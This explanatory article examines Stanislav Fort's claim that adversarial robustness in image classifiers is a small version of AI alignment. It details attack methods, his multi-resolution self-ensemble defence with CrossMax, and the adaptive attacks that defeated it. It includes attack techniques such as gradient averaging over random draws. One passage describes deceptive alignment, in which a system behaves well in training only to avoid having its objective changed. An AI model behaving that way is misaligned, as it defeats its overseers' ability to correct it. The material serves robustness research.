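# Stanislav Fort's case that adversarial attacks on image classifiers are a small version of AI alignment

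## What is an adversarial attack, and why does Fort call it a small version of alignment?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tortoise" or "tank". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. They are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone can alter a picture so slightly that people still see the same thing while the classifier returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. A picture altered on purpose in this way is an adversarial example, and the procedure that searches for one is an adversarial attack.

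AI alignment is the much wider problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher then at Google DeepMind, linked the two in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), posted on 29 August 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites where much AI safety work is first published. The rest of the title describes the vision problem as "a baby version of general AI alignment". Fort says he had earlier worked on the alignment team at Anthropic, and AISLE (2025), a software security company, lists him as a co-founder and chief scientist.

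### How an attack works

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to find the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. In one test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a size of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

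A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. Their method uses the gradient, a list with one number for each colour value in the picture, showing how fast the network's error would grow if that value rose a little. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the error grow:

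attacked picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

That attack takes a single step, while stronger attacks take many smaller ones, recomputing the gradient after each and bringing the picture back into the permitted range if a step moves it outside. Both kinds of attack need the network's weights to compute the gradient. Researchers call this full knowledge of the model white-box access.

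The "permitted range" needs a definition, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a photograph of a tank. For small colour pictures, the usual limit is L∞ = 8/255, where L∞ is the size of the largest single change. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this limit means that no value may change by more than 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, uses this limit. Its creators, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explain in *RobustBench* (2020) that such limits are small enough for the true label to stay the same throughout the permitted range.

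Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. In general nobody can compute this number exactly. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means that the computation needed grows extremely fast with the size of the network. So researchers run attacks and measure the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more pictures. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is, and much of the dispute over Fort's own defence is about whether the attacks used to test it were strong enough.

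### Almost impossible by chance, easy on purpose

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model simple enough to work through by hand to explain why a network can withstand heavy noise but fail under a change nobody can see.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, making a list of 3,072 numbers, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A simple classifier could multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and add up the results. A positive total means "tortoise" and a negative one means "tank". The attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

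If the attacker knows the weights, every change can push the total the same way, and the contributions add up to 3,072 × 0.031, or about 96. If the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is then zero, and the typical size of the effect is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The informed change has about 55 times the effect of the random one, though both move each colour value by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of colour values, so it grows with resolution and is close to 390 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

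Now suppose the tortoise picture has a total of +10. A random change at full strength would flip the label about once in 200 million tries, so a tester who sampled at random would very likely report that the classifier is safe. An attacker who had the weights could flip the label by changing each value by less than one step out of 255. About 10⁹¹⁶ of the roughly 10⁹²⁵ possible patterns of ups and downs at full strength would also flip it. Fort's argument relies on these patterns being a tiny fraction of the total but still enormous in number.

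Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also had some evidence that training on random noise does little to protect a network from attacks. Their ordinary digit classifier mislabelled 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate between 86% and 91%, depending on the type of noise, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

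The two founding papers disagree about how the failures are distributed. Szegedy and colleagues thought they lay in low-probability "pockets" scattered near virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this view, arguing that the failures fill broad, connected regions and that what matters is changing the image in the right direction. The difference is important to anyone hoping to repair the failures one at a time.

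### Fort's five premises

Fort does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Teaching a machine to see and aligning a general AI system both mean conveying to a machine a function that people carry out but cannot write down.
2. The agreement between people and machines is excellent on average, and it improves with scale.
3. Rare but numerous failures remain. Testing on fixed data misses them, and an opponent who looks for them finds them.
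4. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, patches failures one by one and cannot cover the space of possible pictures.
5. Vision is the more constrained of the two problems and already has benchmarks, so it should be easier, and it has to be solved on the way to alignment.

Fort calls what premise 1 describes an implicit human function. People can tell a tortoise from a tank, but nobody can state the rule in terms of pixel values, so they give the machine labelled pictures and let training find some function that fits. With general AI, people need to convey human values, behaviour and preferences, and Fort considers the means equally crude, with no mathematical guarantee in either case. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the paper that presents the defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesise that adversarial examples exist because the network has learned a function that largely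 coincides with the human one but is not identical to it.

The evidence Fort has in mind for premise 2 is that classifiers agree with people on the training pictures, on new pictures of the same kinds of object, and under heavy random noise. Bigger networks with more data do better on practically every such measure. Later work mostly supports this trend. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on random perturbations, geometric masks, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. Ten times more training data was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the rate at which such changes caused errors, and a model ten times larger with a fall of about 13. But the best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for its nearest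 rivals, so robustness did not depend on the quantity of data alone. None of these tests used a particular model's gradients to search for its weak points, which is the kind of test Fort's next premise is about.

#### Failures that a fixed test misses

Fort distinguishes static from dynamic evaluation. A static evaluation checks a system's answers on a fixed set of data. In a dynamic evaluation, an opponent studies the system and looks for inputs on which it fails. Fort compares this to red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its faults. The toy model shows why the two kinds of evaluation can give very different results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the difference as one between agreement in most cases and agreement in all of them.

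Fort gives the example of a picture that a classifier labels "tortoise" with 80% confidence. After a small, well-chosen change to the picture, the classifier labels it "tank" with 99.999% confidence. The classifier therefore places the changed picture well inside the wrong category, and the attacker can choose both the wrong label and, roughly, the confidence.

Fort emphasizes that attacks transfer between models. A cat picture altered so that one model labels it a car will often get the same label from a quite different model, while people still see a cat. He takes this as convincing evidence that machines and people have two fundamentally different approaches to vision. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the first paper on adversarial attacks. They split a set of handwritten digits in two and trained a network on each half. Perturbations made for one network, when scaled up to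 a size of 0.1, caused 43% errors in the other, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. At their original size, around 0.06, they caused only 5.9%, so transfer was far from complete. Goodfellow and colleagues offer a more modest explanation than Fort's. They argue that models trained on the same task end up with similar weights and so are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

He also sees these hidden failures as analogous, "in a way", to deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses this term for a hypothetical AI system that has learned a different objective from the one its developers train for, and that performs well in training only because poor performance would get its objective changed. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid of nine squares is rewarded in training for reaching corner A but has learned the objective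 of reaching corner B. It makes five runs, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged and it can go to B on the remaining three. To behave this way, a system needs an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Fort applies only the outward pattern to vision, in which a system does well on every fixed test but fails under other conditions.

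#### Why patching might not be enough

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows, as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over the weights: the average over pictures of [ the largest error that any permitted change can cause ]

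In practice, the inner part is an attack on the current network. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs the attack, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked versions. It then runs a new attack on the updated network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, a network trained this way reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack within the 8/255 bound. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures.

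Fort sees this as brute force, a way of patching the space of possible pictures by hand. He sees the same habit in AI safety, where developers train chatbots against lists of bad behaviours and users routinely get round the training with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat the restrictions. He thinks vision is in better shape, because its defences hold up to some degree against attackers with white-box access. Mądry and colleagues would describe their method differently, because if the inner maximum is small, no permitted change to the picture will fool the network, including changes nobody listed. Only experiments can show whether training on a sample of attacks gets a network near that point.

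Fort doubts this because of a result in his earlier paper, *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023). He looked for a single perturbation that, when added to many different pictures, would make a classifier assign each one a different class chosen by the attacker. Such perturbations were easy to find. Against a standard network with 1,000 classes, 200 optimisation steps were enough to relabel every picture in batches of up to about 160.

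He then used the number of pictures to estimate how many regions with different labels surround a single picture. The estimate assumes that each picture has N regions around it, that the classifier confidently assigns a label to each region, and that a perturbation lands in one of them more or less at random. With C classes, the chance of hitting the chosen class is 1/C for one picture and (1/C)ⁿ for n pictures at once. For a suitable perturbation to exist, N therefore has to be at least about Cⁿ, which is 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 classes and 100 pictures. Fort says only that the exponent is in the hundreds or so and uses 10¹⁰⁰ as a round figure, but the difference hardly matters at that scale. He calls adding all of those regions to a training set with their correct labels "virtually impossible".

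Fort calls this a toy model, and it assumes that the surroundings of different pictures are unrelated. The perturbations were also well above 8/255, which is large for the field, so the estimate covers a wider neighbourhood than the one in which researchers measure robust accuracy. The experiment directly shows how much freedom an attacker has. Fort also found that a single perturbation could relabel fewer pictures when he averaged the outputs of several networks, a result that points towards the defence he built a year later.

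#### The easier problem first

The case for starting with vision is partly practical. There is no agreed test for whether a system shares human values, but there is one for whether a classifier still recognises a tortoise under attack, with a fixed bound on the attacker and a public ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% under attack. After more than a decade of work, the leading defence still fails on about a quarter of the pictures, even though they are tiny and have only ten possible labels.

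Fort wants the safety community to test ideas on the problem of adversarial attacks before anyone applies them to general AI. He also makes the stronger claim that, because the two problems have a similar structure, this one "simply has to be solved along the way".

His premises rest on different kinds of support. Premises 2, 3 and 4 make empirical claims about vision. Researchers can measure how well classifiers agree with people, how often attacks succeed and how far adversarial training gets, although his figure for the number of regions around a picture is an estimate from a toy model. Premise 1 is an analogy between two tasks. Every step from a finding about classifiers to an expectation about general AI is also an analogy, including the comparisons with deceptive alignment and jailbreaks. In premise 5, it is a fact that vision has benchmarks and a judgement that vision is the easier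 problem. The claim that alignment has to pass through vision is an inference from the analogy, and no experiment on image classifiers could establish it.

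## How does Fort's defence work, and what did he report?

Fort published his own attempt at the vision problem, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, in August 2024, the same month as his argument. He wrote it with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, also at Google DeepMind. Fort doubted that patching failures one at a time could work, so they changed the classifier itself and treated adversarial training as an optional extra. They mostly start from ResNet152, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They give the network several versions of each picture at once, read predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last one, and combine the predictions with a rule meant to stop any single one from dominating.

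### Several resolutions in one input

The pictures come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and are 32 by 32 pixels; CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The defence shrinks each picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, then enlarges the small copies back to full size, which leaves them blurred. It adds random noise to the original and the three blurred copies, shifts each by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. It then stacks the four versions, each with three colour channels, into a single 12-channel input for the network to classify. The network needs a new first layer to accept the 12 channels and a new last layer for the new classes, followed by a short round of further training.

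The coarse copies restrict the attacker. The 4 by 4 copy holds only 48 numbers, against 3,072 in the full picture, and each of its pixels summarises a block of 64 original ones. Fine speckle mostly averages out over a block that size, so to alter this copy an attacker has to shift whole blocks in the same direction. The network still receives the full-resolution version too, where fine speckle can still mislead it.

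Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades. These cover between 2 and 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while the centre of the retina resolves detail of about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest movement shifts the image by at least one "pixel". Larger movements bring an object into parts of the retina where vision is less sharp and less colourful. People therefore classify a stream of varied views rather than the single sharp still that a standard classifier gets. Microsaccades are usually thought to stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust, but did not test this on people.

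During the further training, large training steps could still make the network accurate on unaltered pictures, but only small steps also made it robust. Robust accuracy peaked early and then fell as training went on.

### Reading the intermediate layers

Networks like this one process a picture in stages, detecting edges and textures first, then parts of objects, then whole objects. If an attacker alters a picture of a car so that the network classifies it as a tortoise, the middle layers might respond to a shell and legs, or they might still respond to wheels and doors.

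Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained linear probes, each a single layer of weights that converts the activity at one point in the network into a score for each class, without changing the network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 pictures at a strength of 8/255, aiming to change the network's final answer. The attack reduced the probes' accuracy only slightly at most layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. They then aimed attacks at individual layers. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but the damage stayed mostly within the same part of the network (early, middle or late).

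The probe experiments suggested using one network as a panel of predictors, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call a self-ensemble. These experiments are weaker evidence for the defence than they may look, because each attack targeted only one layer, while an attacker with white-box access to a self-ensemble can target all of its layers together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected this to be much harder, since a single small change to the image would have to mislead every stage of processing consistently.

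### CrossMax

The usual way to combine predictors is to average their scores, which lets an attacker make one predictor so confident that it outweighs the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Averaging is reliable when the predictors make ordinary mistakes, but it can fail when an attacker puts this kind of pressure on the scores.

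Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid and so gains nothing by exaggerating. CrossMax similarly ignores the most extreme score for each class. It has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
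3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. The class with the highest median wins.

The early layers in a self-ensemble are less accurate than the late ones, so the last step uses a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

Suppose three predictors score a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third into a very confident "car":

| Predictor | Scores for cat, dog, car | After step 1 | After step 2 |
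|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| Second | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, −2 |
| Third (fooled) | 0, 0, 12 | −12, −12, 0 | −12, −11, 0 |
| Combined | mean: 1.67, 0.67, 4 | | median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean picks "car" and CrossMax picks "cat". Raising the fooled predictor's 12 to 1,000 would not change the CrossMax result at all.

A plain median of the original scores would also pick "cat" here, so the evidence for the two subtractions has to come from experiments. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten copies of a smaller network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the combined classifier at 4/255, half the usual limit. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the order above, 4% with no subtraction or only the first, and 0% with only the second or with both in reverse order. Reversing the steps in the example makes the answer "dog", which none of the three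 predictors chose, and this gives some idea of why the order matters. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the second subtraction "less intuitive" and leave to future work a theoretical account of why CrossMax helps.

They repeated the comparison on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with some adversarial training. CrossMax scored 57.81%, against 46.88% without the subtractions. Replacing the last step with a mean gave 39.06%. They took this moderate drop as a sign that the defence did not rely on gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction of nearby adversarial examples from the attack without removing them. This check is indirect because it changes the defence but keeps the same kind of attack.

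### The reported scores

The main results come from tests against AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that results would not depend on how well a researcher tunes an attack. It runs four attacks in sequence. Two are many-step gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, and one of the others, Square, does not use gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their headline figures with a slower version, which is meant for classifiers that contain randomness and uses two gradient attacks. They did not tune their defence against it.

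The best scores belong to three self-ensembles from separate training runs, which CrossMax combines once more. The adversarial training was light, using the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. All figures in this table are percentages:

| Pictures | Adversarial training | Test pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Headline robust accuracy | After first attack | After second attack | Leaderboard best at the time |
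|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 128 | 90.20 | 71.88 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 128 | 87.00 | 78.13 | 73.44 | 72.65 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 512 | 67.71 | 48.16 | 40.63 | 37.32 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 512 | 61.17 | 51.28 | 44.60 | 43.04 | 42.67 |

Without any adversarial training, the defence came close to the best CIFAR-10 model on the headline figures and beat the best CIFAR-100 model by more than 5 points. With adversarial training, it beat the best models on both datasets.

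The CIFAR-10 lead was measured on only 128 pictures. The gap between 78.13% and 73.71% amounts to fewer than six pictures, and sampling error alone could move the score by about 7 points either way. The CIFAR-100 results use four times as many pictures and show larger leads, so chance is less likely to explain them.

A bigger problem is that the figures in the headline column are higher than those in the two columns beside it, although all three are supposed to describe the same attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do not explain the gap, but their definition of the headline figure probably does. They feed the attacked pictures back into the network and count the correct answers, whereas AutoAttack drops a picture from its running tally as soon as an attack succeeds on it. For an ordinary classifier the two counts agree, because the same picture always gets the same label. This defence applies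 new random noise and shifts each time it classifies a picture, so a picture that fooled it once may get the right label on the next try.

Whether the defence set a record depends on which count is used, and which count is fairer depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many. On the running tally, both CIFAR-10 scores are below the leaderboard best. On CIFAR-100, the version without adversarial training is 5 points behind the best, and the version with it is practically level.

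Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) roughly reproduced the AutoAttack scores in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with Fort's public code and got 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, before attacks designed for this defence brought both below 14%. They attribute the original paper's higher scores to larger models and longer training, which the public code does not include.

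Fort and Lakshminarayanan report how much each part contributes. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the stacked resolutions alone gave 41.44%, a self-ensemble gave 53.12%, and three self-ensembles together gave the 71.88% in the table. On CIFAR-100, the same three setups gave 25.00%, 46.29% and 48.16%, so nearly all the gain came from the first two parts.

Using CrossMax to combine three snapshots from the end of a single CIFAR-10 training run, without any intermediate layers, raised the score from 41.44% to 67.97%. The gain looks odd because snapshots that close together are nearly the same classifier, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan call it somewhat surprising. The combined classifier could be more robust, or CrossMax could make adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find.

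ImageNet training alone does not explain the scores. A ResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 64.06% as a self-ensemble on 1,024 pictures. Counted by the running tally, though, the same network scored 44.53%, almost 20 points lower.

### Was it 100 to 1,000 times cheaper?

In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort says the defence matched or beat the best results with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. *Ensemble everything everywhere* includes no measured comparison of compute, but published training details allow a rough check against the leading CIFAR-10 model.

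Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented that model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic pictures, using a 10-step attack that made each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. If they used each picture once, the training was equivalent to about 2.7 billion ordinary passes over single pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained three networks, each on 50,000 pictures for 13 rounds, which comes to about 2 million passes. The 2024 model therefore took about 1,400 times as many passes, or 900 times as many if Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained for 20 rounds, as the caption to their results says.

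So the claim is plausible for the extra training the defence needs. But the estimate assumes that a pass through either network takes the same compute, and it leaves out the original ImageNet training. Including that training would narrow the gap considerably. The saving also matters only to the extent that the classifier trained with less compute is as robust as the other one.

### Attacks that draw recognisable objects

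Besides the scores, Fort and Lakshminarayanan offer evidence organised around their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. They reason that if the only way to change the label is to change what the picture shows, the machine's function must be close to the human one. Fort (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Adversariální útoky*, his slides for a talk in Prague that October, where he states that only interpretable attacks work.

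Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise. Against the multi-resolution network, an attack aimed at "apple" added an edge that split a pear into two apples, and one aimed at "mountain" turned a white cloud into snow on a peak. When started from a plain grey image, the same procedure drew recognisable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show four attempts for each of the 100 classes to show that they did not pick the best. An ordinary network and the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 leader also labelled an apple drawn this way as "apple", while pictures made by attacking either of those two got the intended label only from the network under attack.

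These pictures show that the network has learned something about how objects look. They are weaker evidence about robustness at 8/255, because the attacks that altered existing pictures could change colour values by up to 128 steps out of 255, sixteen times the usual limit, and the attacks that started from grey did not have to stay close to any picture. A network could respond sensibly to large changes and still misclassify pictures altered within the small range used to measure robust accuracy.

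Fort and Lakshminarayanan also applied the multi-resolution idea to the attack. They wrote the change to a 224 by 224 picture as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together instead of adjusting the pixels directly. Adjusting a coarse layer changes large areas of the picture at once, which favours broad shapes over speckle. With some noise and random shifts added, this method turned ordinary ImageNet classifiers into simple image generators.

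The method also worked on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. Changing a picture's pixels directly to match a description of Cambridge produced only noise. Random noise during the search brought a hint of structure, random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and the full set of resolutions gave a clear image. Pictures made in a similar way also misled several commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

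A commenter on Fort's post pointed out that the CLIP method closely resembles VQGAN+CLIP, a popular way of making images in 2021. Both repeatedly adjust an image so that CLIP scores it as a closer match to a text, averaging over random shifts and similar changes. The main difference is that VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the compressed code of a separate image generator (Crowson and Biderman, 2022), while Fort's method needs no generator.

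Fort developed the technique further with Jonathan Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI, who had already explored a similar approach in an open-source project. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) credit both that project and VQGAN+CLIP. Their method makes a picture in 100 steps, which takes seconds on one graphics processor. It can also transfer styles and roughly reconstruct a picture from the 512 numbers CLIP reduces it to. Without a correction, though, CLIP tends to favour pictures with the description written in them, and some CLIP models made poor generators for no obvious reason.

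Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may result from searches that ignore the structure of natural images, rather than from a basic limitation of classifiers. Their results also complicate the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. They produced meaningful pictures from ordinary CLIP models, which small, noise-like changes can still fool, by changing only how the search worked. Whether an attack looks meaningful therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as the model, and a defender cannot count on attackers choosing a method that produces recognisable pictures.

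## Did the defence withstand attacks designed for it?

AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every classifier, whereas researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence had to pass this harder test by their own standard, because they wanted a model that agrees with people even when "active, motivated attackers" try to undermine it. Two outside teams tried adaptive attacks on the defence. The first published result contained a serious error, which Fort found, but the corrected attack still reduced the defence's robust accuracy to between 11% and 14%.

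### An attack that broke its own limit

In 2024 Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein posted a comment titled "Robustness evaluation seems invalid" on OpenReview, a site for public peer review. Croce and Hein had designed AutoAttack, the test whose results they doubted in this case.

On 22 November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The attack supposedly stayed within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both known for breaking published defences.

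Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbations, and got inconsistent results. He then read the other team's code and found the reason, which he explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code kept every colour value within 8 steps of the picture the round started from. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the permitted range moved with the attack. Fort measured a largest change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. These are close to the maximum possible change of 8n/255 after n rounds, which reaches 160/255 after 20.

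Changes that large make the test meaningless. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 128 steps can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier could then recover the label. One attacked picture that Fort reproduces had changed by 83/255, and the damage is easy to see.

Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024. Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later, calling it "an unfortunate mistake".

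Fort also ran his own adaptive attack, which stayed within 8/255. He tested a stronger version of the defence that used predictions from all 54 layers of ResNet152, whereas the other team had worked from a quick public demonstration. He measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 and called this "non-trivial". The figure is preliminary, and Fort does not report the number of pictures or the attack settings. It does refute the claim of near-zero robustness for that version. But if the true value was in the twenties, it was about half of the 46% that a single self-ensemble had scored in the original paper, and well below the 42.67% of the best CIFAR-100 model on the leaderboard. Fort's test therefore suggests that AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's robustness by a wide margin.

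### How the defence hid its weak points

The two critical teams then published a corrected evaluation together. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the high AutoAttack scores to gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the gradient did not point towards them. They support this with two diagnostics.

The error surface shows how the classifier's error changes as a test image moves by small amounts in various directions. On a smooth surface, the slope at one point is a good guide to where the error rises further away. This defence's surface is full of spikes, so the slope at any point mostly reflects the nearest spike.

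Two parts of the design help explain the spikes. Because the defence uses random noise and shifts, each gradient is specific to one random draw. With CrossMax, a different predictor may also supply the score that counts for a class as the attacker changes the picture, which changes the gradient abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen this as a strength, describing it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. It does make successful attacks harder to find, but there may be just as many of them.

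The other diagnostic checks the attack with a version of what software developers call a unit test, a small check whose right answer is known in advance. The testers set up cases in which an adversarial example certainly exists within the limit, so a sound attack should find one nearly every time. The original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time, so its results cannot support a claim that few adversarial examples exist elsewhere.

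The corrected attack deals with the two sources of trouble separately. To deal with the randomness, the attacker computes the gradient many times on the same picture and follows the average:

gradient to follow = average over random draws r of [ gradient of the error at x under draw r ]

If the random parts of the gradients are independent, averaging 100 of them shrinks the random part to a tenth of its size and leaves the shared part unchanged. To deal with CrossMax, the attacker searches on a copy of the classifier without it, so that the gradient reflects all the predictors together. The attacker then tests the finished pictures on the complete defence, with CrossMax and the randomness restored. A picture within the limit that fools the complete defence is an adversarial example, even if the attacker found it using a simplified copy.

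Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the corrected attack on 100 pictures from each dataset, against the models they had trained with Fort's code. All figures are percentages:

| Pictures | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack, first version (over the limit) | Adaptive attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 4 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 1 | 13.6 |

So the error had exaggerated the damage by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Changes within the limit caused the remaining losses of 51 and 34 points. With 100 pictures, sampling error could move either corrected figure by 6 or 7 points, far too little to explain these losses. On CIFAR-10 the defence did about as well as random guessing among the ten classes, which would be right 10% of the time whatever the attacker did. On CIFAR-100 guessing would be right 1% of the time, so some real robustness seems to remain there.

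Machine learning researcher Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, reached a similar verdict on CrossMax alone. Jordan trained ten separate networks and combined them in two ways, with CrossMax and by the standard method. A many-step gradient attack on the CrossMax version left it with 77.8% accuracy. The standard ensemble, which has no defence, scored 78.4% on the same attacked pictures, so the attack had failed to make pictures that would fool even the undefended ensemble. When Jordan attacked the standard ensemble instead and gave those pictures to both, the standard ensemble scored 2.4% and CrossMax 2.2%.

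This test leaves out the multi-resolution input and the intermediate layers, so it doesn't measure what they contribute. It does show that the two ways of combining predictions fail on nearly the same pictures, which explains why attacking a copy without CrossMax works so well.

### A precedent for the misleading score

Another defence had already produced a similar gap. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data. They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picked one at random for each prediction. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They built it to study this failure, not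 to propose a real defence.

The two cases are similar in several specific ways. Boytsov and colleagues point out that AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan used, relies entirely on the kind of attack that gradient masking defeats. Adding the Square attack might not have helped, because Boytsov and colleagues found that it too can be weak against a randomised ensemble. They also produced masked gradients by training with extremely small steps, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that only small steps made their own network robust. This similarity is a reason to suspect that small steps masked the gradients in that network too, but the question remains open.

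RobustBench excludes randomised defences because they often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, according to its entry rules as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared with the leaderboard's best entries would therefore not have been eligible. RobustBench also welcomes adaptive evaluations by outsiders, to get the best available estimate of each model's robustness. For the version of the defence that outsiders could train, the best available estimate is now the corrected one.

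### The versions nobody outside could test

Fort has a fair complaint about the scope of this result, which does not cover his best-scoring models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could not test his larger models or the adversarially trained ones because he did not release them. His result of more than 20% for the 54-layer version may mean that a stronger model holds up better than the released one, or that his attack was weaker than theirs. Nobody else can tell which without the weights.

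The adversarially trained versions would probably do better than 11%, because adversarial training gives a network some robustness regardless of the rest of the defence. To support Fort's case, they would also have to do better than networks given the same training without the multi-resolution input and CrossMax, and no adaptive test has made that comparison.

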